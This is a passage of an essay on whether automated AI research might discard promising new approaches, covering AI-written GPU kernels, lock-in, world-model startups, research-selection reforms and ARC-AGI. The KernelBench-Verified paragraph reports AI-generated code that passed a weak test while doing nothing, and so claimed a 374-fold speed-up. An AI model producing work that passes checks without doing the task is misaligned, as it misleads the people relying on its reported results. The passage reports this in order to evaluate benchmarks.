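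People could set broader targets, but they might not want to. A company can compare 100 ideas overnight if each score takes five minutes, while a fair trial of a new paradigm might take years and then fail. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, so for now the third premise depends partly on how patient they are.

In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) worries that automated research could reduce the diversity of approaches in science, and considers it unproven that AI can produce paradigm shifts. But he also expects AI systems to connect distant fields, since they learn from the literature of all of them. His example is an OpenAI model that in May 2026 disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. The model used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem.

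That is good evidence that an AI system can depart from the usual methods. It is weaker evidence that one would stay with an immature approach, because mathematicians can check a counterexample as soon as they have it. The model didn't have to spend years working on a method that still did worse than the old one.

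## Whether a discarded approach can survive elsewhere or return

If automated research drops a promising new approach, the field loses it only if nobody else develops it and nobody returns to it later. The fourth premise of the pruning argument is that neither will happen. History gives some reason to doubt this, since commercial uses and public grants sustained work on neural networks when they were out of favor. AI could also weaken the premise by greatly reducing the resources needed to test a neglected approach properly.

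### Cheaper development

A new method often runs slowly because nobody has written fast code for it. Each operation in a neural network, such as multiplying two matrices, runs on a graphics processor (GPU) as a small program called a GPU kernel (unrelated to kernel methods). Writing a fast one takes rare expertise, and *AKG kernel Agent* (2025) notes that optimised versions for new models and new chips often arrive late. If AI systems could write GPU kernels well, a new method might get within weeks the kind of fast code that took years to develop for established methods.

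Much of the early testing used *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 250 tasks. In each task, a model receives ordinary PyTorch code and has to write a faster program that gives the same results. Some of the reported gains were not real. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models. Under the usual rules, the best of them, GPT-5.5, wrote code that was on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. The figure fell to 0.88, slower than PyTorch, when a standard PyTorch speed setting was switched on and the code was checked on more varied inputs. One program that was supposed to set negative numbers to zero returned its input unchanged. It passed because the original test contained no negative numbers, and it scored a 374-fold speed-up.

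Those models wrote each program in one go, without seeing how it ran. Agents that measure and revise their code do much better. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that starts with only the plain PyTorch definition of each operation. On 209 problems, its code was on average 4.40 times as fast as an optimised PyTorch baseline, as timed by the benchmark's website. The system keeps slower versions as possible starting points, as the archives in some research agents do. On the best path for one problem, 76 of the 270 steps did not make the code any faster.

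Starting from a plain definition matters because a new approach may have nothing else. *ForgeKernel* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that matched or beat expert code in 25 of 29 tests, but the system begins by studying how an already fast program behaves.

Faster parts don't necessarily make a much faster model. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) put code from five agents into complete models that already ran on well-tuned software. Four of the agents had made individual parts 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast on average, but the complete models ran at most 1.25 times as fast on average. Only 22 of 110 attempts to install an agent's code worked without repairs.

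Part of the reason is arithmetic. If the rewritten parts take up a share p of the running time and become s times as fast, then

speed-up of the whole model = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.2 and s = 6.6, the whole model runs only 1.20 times as fast.

The gains also varied between models. Large language models stayed within 6% of their existing speed, while gated linear attention, a less common way of processing text, ran 1.5 times as fast. Oliaro and colleagues attribute these differences to how much of the running time the rewritten code accounts for. A popular type of object detector gained even more, so the results don't show that less developed designs have the most to gain.

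In the earlier example of unsuitable chips, the newcomer ran ten times slower than the incumbent and lost to it. The incumbent's error was 0.126. The table shows how the comparison would change if AI-written code made the newcomer's operations 4.4 times as fast.

| Newcomer's code | Examples in the same time | Newcomer error |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 100,000 | 0.190 |
| Faster code for 80% of the running time | 262,000 | 0.142 |
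| Faster code for all of the running time | 440,000 | 0.122 |

The new method overtakes the established one only in the last case. Better code can therefore reverse a ranking, but only if it speeds up nearly everything the new method does. It can't help much if the slowness comes from the chip itself, or if the method needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

A serious objection is that computing power for large trials will stay scarce even if engineering becomes nearly free. Suppose engineering and computing each make up half the cost of a fair trial for a new approach. Free engineering would halve that cost, but it would also make competing ideas cheaper to prepare. If ten times as many ideas then competed for the same computers, each would be less likely to get a long trial.

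Qu and colleagues ran into a small version of this problem when they had more than a thousand agents working at once. The rate of reliable measurements limited their search, not the number of agents. Measuring a new paradigm could take weeks of training, whereas a GPU kernel needs only a short timing run.

So automated engineering should help most with new approaches that need better code or settings and whose quality is visible in a fairly short trial. It helps much less with an approach that looks good only after a very large trial.

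### Reviving an idea from published work

Dropped ideas usually survive in papers, so someone can pick them up decades later. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each weight in a neural network should change. Seppo Linnainmaa set out its mathematical core in his 1970 master's thesis on rounding errors, which was written in Finnish and did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos applied similar techniques to neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but the method became popular only after 1986. Long short-term memory, a network design published in 1997, gathered citations slowly for about a decade before it was used in phone voice assistants.

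AI systems that can read the literature of every field might shorten such delays. A system looking for a way to train neural networks could in principle find a thesis on rounding errors written in any language. It would still need a reason to try the idea, and a poor score reported in an old paper would count against trying it.

Kernel methods have partly returned as a source of theory that helps explain the neural networks that displaced them. Diaz-Rodriguez describes a theoretical result that a neural network with extremely wide layers trains like a kernel method with a fixed kernel. This describes the early part of training well in large real networks. Another result is that training a simple classifier on cleanly separable examples pushes it towards the widest possible margin, which is what a support vector machine is designed to find. Researchers have since observed margins growing in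 deep networks too. These results recover a little of the understanding that the field gave up when it switched to neural networks, but they have not returned support vector machines to the leaderboards.

Papers don't preserve everything researchers know about an approach. In *Should attention be all we need?* (2022), Fishman and Hancox-Li point out that researchers have built up skills and intuitions about getting neural networks to work. People who worked on an abandoned approach had such skills too, and that knowledge can disappear when they retire or change fields. Losing even a small detail can matter a great deal. Someone reviving convolutional networks from a description that left out rectification might have got the same poor early scores on Caltech-101 and concluded that the critics were right.

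Agents could recover some lost skills by trial and error, because they can keep testing through hundreds of variations. This works best when each test is quick. It is harder when the missing knowledge is about how the method behaves over weeks of training on thousands of chips.

### Lock-in

In 1989, the economist W. Brian Arthur described how a technology can become locked in. If a technology gets better as more people adopt it, a small early lead can grow until rivals can't catch up, even if one of them would have been better in the long run.

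Suppose that a method's usefulness to a researcher depends on how many people already use it, because they write its software and share what they learn:

incumbent's usefulness = 20 + 0.1 × number of users

newcomer's usefulness = 8 + 0.4 × number of users

The first researcher to choose would get 20 from the incumbent or 8 from the newcomer, and so chooses the incumbent. After 100 people have made the same choice, the incumbent is worth 30 and the newcomer is still worth 8. If all 100 had chosen the newcomer, it would be worth 48, so the group ended up with the worse method even though each researcher chose the one worth more at the time.

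Fishman and Hancox-Li think machine learning works much like this. Each decision to stay with neural networks adds to their software and published findings, which makes it easier to stay the next time. One of their examples is the spiking network, whose units respond only when their inputs change, as brain cells do. Researchers have known about it since the 1990s, and it uses much less energy, but it never caught on, largely because it is poorly suited to standard chips. Fishman and Hancox-Li argue that the only way to find out whether spiking networks would have won is to put a similar amount of work into them.

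They also describe the drawbacks of a field settling on one architecture, in this case the transformer. Scientists in other fields often check a result by seeing whether different methods give the same answer. Suppose two methods each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If both are versions of the same architecture and always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 80%. An alternative can be useful as a check without being the best method, but it has to be fast and accurate enough for real work, which rules out an approach that survives only in old papers.

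Fishman and Hancox-Li accept that using one kind of model across fields has benefits. Vision researchers can now borrow techniques from papers about language, which was harder when each field had its own kind of model. Much of the transformer's lead in vision came from engineering improvements that also worked in other designs, and convolutional networks that adopted them became competitive again on large image collections. This recovery was possible because convolutional networks could use the same software and many of the same techniques as transformers.

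Lock-in can end when something outside the field changes, as it did when researchers became able to run neural networks on graphics processors made for games. Automated research might also end it. In the example, each researcher chooses alone, so nobody wants to be the newcomer's first user. A laboratory with thousands of agents could assign 56 of them to the newcomer at once. If each agent contributed as much as a human user, the newcomer would be worth 30.4, slightly more than the incumbent. But the laboratory would first have to suspect that the newcomer improves faster with use, which present scores don't measure.

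### Laboratories outside the mainstream

Some investors are paying for alternatives to large language models. The largest new investment among the companies described here is in AMI, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta in November 2025. According to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he considers language models useful but a dead end for reaching human-level intelligence, and has raised $1.03 billion to develop an alternative. Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he was still calling them a dead end in July 2026.

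AMI is working on *world models*, which predict how a situation will change instead of which word comes next. A world model for a robot might predict where a cup will end up if the robot pushes it. The model predicts a simplified representation of what matters, rather than every detail of the camera image, much of which is noise.

ABC Money's *AI World Models Funding Explodes To $1B For LeCun Startup* (2026) put the value of LeCun's startup, AMI, at $3.5 billion before the investment. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it was starting with fundamental research and was not a company that releases a product within three months. As of March 2026, LeCun had given no date for a first world model. The funding shows that investors will wait for this approach, but it is not evidence that the approach works.

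Aether AI is a smaller example. Dina (2026) reports in *Aether AI raises $20mn to build causal world models* that Biwei Huang, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, founded the company to build models of cause and effect for robots. Older companies are raising money for world models too. World Labs raised $1 billion in early 2026, and Odyssey, founded in 2023, raised $310 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion, according to The Decoder's *Amazon, Nvidia, and AMD bet $310 million on AI startup*.

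These investments count against the fourth premise in its strongest form, because people are developing something other than language models. But world models are usually neural networks, and they run on much the same chips. Nvidia invested in AMI, and its venture arm invested in Odyssey. An approach that didn't use such chips would be harder to fund. Investors also favour people with strong reputations. LeCun has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and his company raised about 50 times as much as Aether AI. Somebody unknown with an equally good idea might raise nothing. LeBrun joked that within six months every company would be calling itself a world model company to raise money.

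Outside laboratories are most useful if they judge ideas independently. Suppose that ten laboratories each have a 90% chance of dropping a promising new approach. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten drop it is only 35%. If they all use the same AI system with the same benchmarks, that chance could be close to 90%. AI already seems to be making researchers' choices more alike. Lotfi and colleagues cite an analysis of 41 million papers which found that AI tools increase scientists' individual output but narrow the range of topics they study as a group. Those scientists were still choosing their own topics, so the effect could be larger when AI systems choose them.

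### Keeping ideas until someone finds a use for them

A discarded idea may turn out to be useful for something its inventors never intended. Biologists use the term *exaptation* when a body part takes on a new function. Some of the small bones in the human ear, for example, were once part of our ancestors' jaws. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in research. Engineers developed magnetrons for radar and later used them in microwave ovens. Bernhard Riemann developed his geometry of curved spaces in 1854 without a physical application, and sixty years later Einstein needed it for general relativity.

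Machine learning methods have also found uses beyond the problems they were built for. U-Net began as a network for outlining structures in medical images and later became the core of image generators. Attention, the central operation of the transformer, came out of work on translation. AlphaFold 2 later adapted transformer designs to predict the shapes of proteins, a use nobody had planned.

For this to happen, an idea has to survive until a new use appears. A field that selects by benchmark scores loses some ideas before then, which Lotfi and colleagues call an "exaptation tax". This differs from the loss in the pruning argument, where the discarded newcomer would eventually have won at the original task. An idea that could have found a new use might never have been good at its original task, so even a perfect forecast of its later scores on that task would not have saved it.

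Lotfi and colleagues think that judging new approaches by old benchmarks does the most harm in AI safety research. Researchers can test whether a system recognizes a bird in a photograph because the question has a definite answer, but people have not yet agreed on standards for whether a system is safe or understandable. Critics reply that safety research needs better measurement, not less. Lotfi and colleagues agree that it needs measurements, but object to using them to choose research before anyone has checked that they reflect the real goal.

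They propose several changes to how the field selects research. One is to run separate rankings side by side. Suppose that a conference has room for two papers and scores each for benchmark results and novelty:

| Paper | Benchmark score | Novelty score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 7.0 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 7.0 |
| C | 3 | 10 | 6.5 |

Under a single average, the conference accepts A and B. If it takes the best paper from each ranking, it accepts A and C.

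Another proposal is a partial lottery, in which reviewers reject papers or grant applications below a basic standard and then choose at random among those that are nearly equal. If reviewers all tend to favour benchmark gains, an unusual paper may fall just short every time. In a lottery of 40 papers for ten places, it would have a 25% chance each time and a 58% chance of getting in at least once in three attempts. An automated research system could easily assign some of its longer trials the same way.

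Lotfi and colleagues also want venues and funding for exploratory work, with a time limit and a later check on how it turned out. The time limit fits the earlier calculation, in which each failed year makes another year less worthwhile. But the limit is hard to set, as it is with Lakatos's advice to shelter young programmes.

Diaz-Rodriguez suggests a different test of a young idea. Its supporters would say what pattern it should produce in a working model, then run an experiment to look for it. An idea could pass without beating any record, and a small laboratory could afford the experiment. The test would be more useful for ideas meant to explain something than for methods expected only to perform well eventually.

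The most basic objection that Lotfi and colleagues answer is that nobody can observe the losses. All their examples are ideas that succeeded, so no evidence could show that benchmarks had led researchers to abandon a good one. They concede that they can't name the lost ideas, but compare this to conservation. Biologists can't say which extinct species would have proved essential, and most people still accept that variety is worth protecting. They add that other researchers have measured stagnation in the range of topics in AI research.

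The comparison supports keeping some variety but doesn't show how much. They argue that if they are wrong, the only harm is "some inefficiency", while if they are right, the field may be discarding what it most needs. That reasoning would justify almost any amount of protection. A funder with a fixed budget would also need to know how often discarded approaches later succeed, which can't be calculated from their list of successes.

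Critics also say that protection would shelter bad research. Lotfi and colleagues accept that some protected work will fail and that they can't tell which neglected work is excellent and which deserves neglect. They reply that protected research would still have to meet a standard, such as rigour or novelty, instead of a benchmark score. Such a standard excludes careless work, but a careful and original idea can still be a dead end, as capsule networks may prove to be.

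One could also object that rich industrial laboratories already explore freely, so conferences and grants don't need reform. AMI is some evidence for this. But relying on these laboratories would let a few organisations decide which questions get explored, and they might neglect questions whose answers benefit everyone but earn little. AMI's investors are interested in robots and manufacturing, which fits that worry. Universities wouldn't necessarily choose better questions, but they would add variety by choosing different ones.

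One historical example suggests that reviewers aren't always as strict as some fear. The 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to spot the fakes, did not claim to beat existing methods. One reviewer thought it might not be strong enough, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in the field.

### What happened on ARC-AGI

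Another way to help newcomers is to create a benchmark on which the incumbent does badly. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, is a recent test of this strategy. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Its creator, François Chollet, wanted to test how well a system copes with unfamiliar problems, for which stored knowledge is little help. Language models were weak at such problems at the time.

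In 2025, some very small networks attracted attention on the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark. They were *recursive*, meaning that each one ran repeatedly to improve a draft answer. The Tiny Recursive Model, from October, had about 7 million weights and was trained only on puzzles of this kind. It solved about 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% in the harder ARC-AGI-2, better than several language models thousands of times its size. It would have scored nothing on a test of general knowledge or programming, and few people would have noticed it.

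The opportunity was brief. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported a score of 3.0% for general-purpose models on ARC-AGI-2. Sixteen months later, OpenAI reported 95.0% for its GPT-6 Astra model. The second figure comes from the model's developer, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the difference in source cannot explain such a large improvement.

The new benchmark gave newcomers a chance by removing the incumbent's head start and rewarding an ability that older tests had mostly missed. The incumbent could still compete, because large laboratories also wanted high scores and had far more money and computing power to get them. An automated research system would probably close such a gap even faster, since a new benchmark is the kind of target it can work on.

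Sixteen months is also short compared with the 17 years that neural translation needed. Protecting neural translation for that long would have taken a long series of new tests like this one. A limit on computing power would protect a new approach for longer, because the incumbent couldn't overcome it by spending more. If the score included the cost of each solved puzzle, a network with 7 million weights could also compete on cost.

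The 95.0% is not enough to judge how promising small recursive models are, because the comparison is between a method that a few people had worked on for months and the product of one of the world's largest research programmes.
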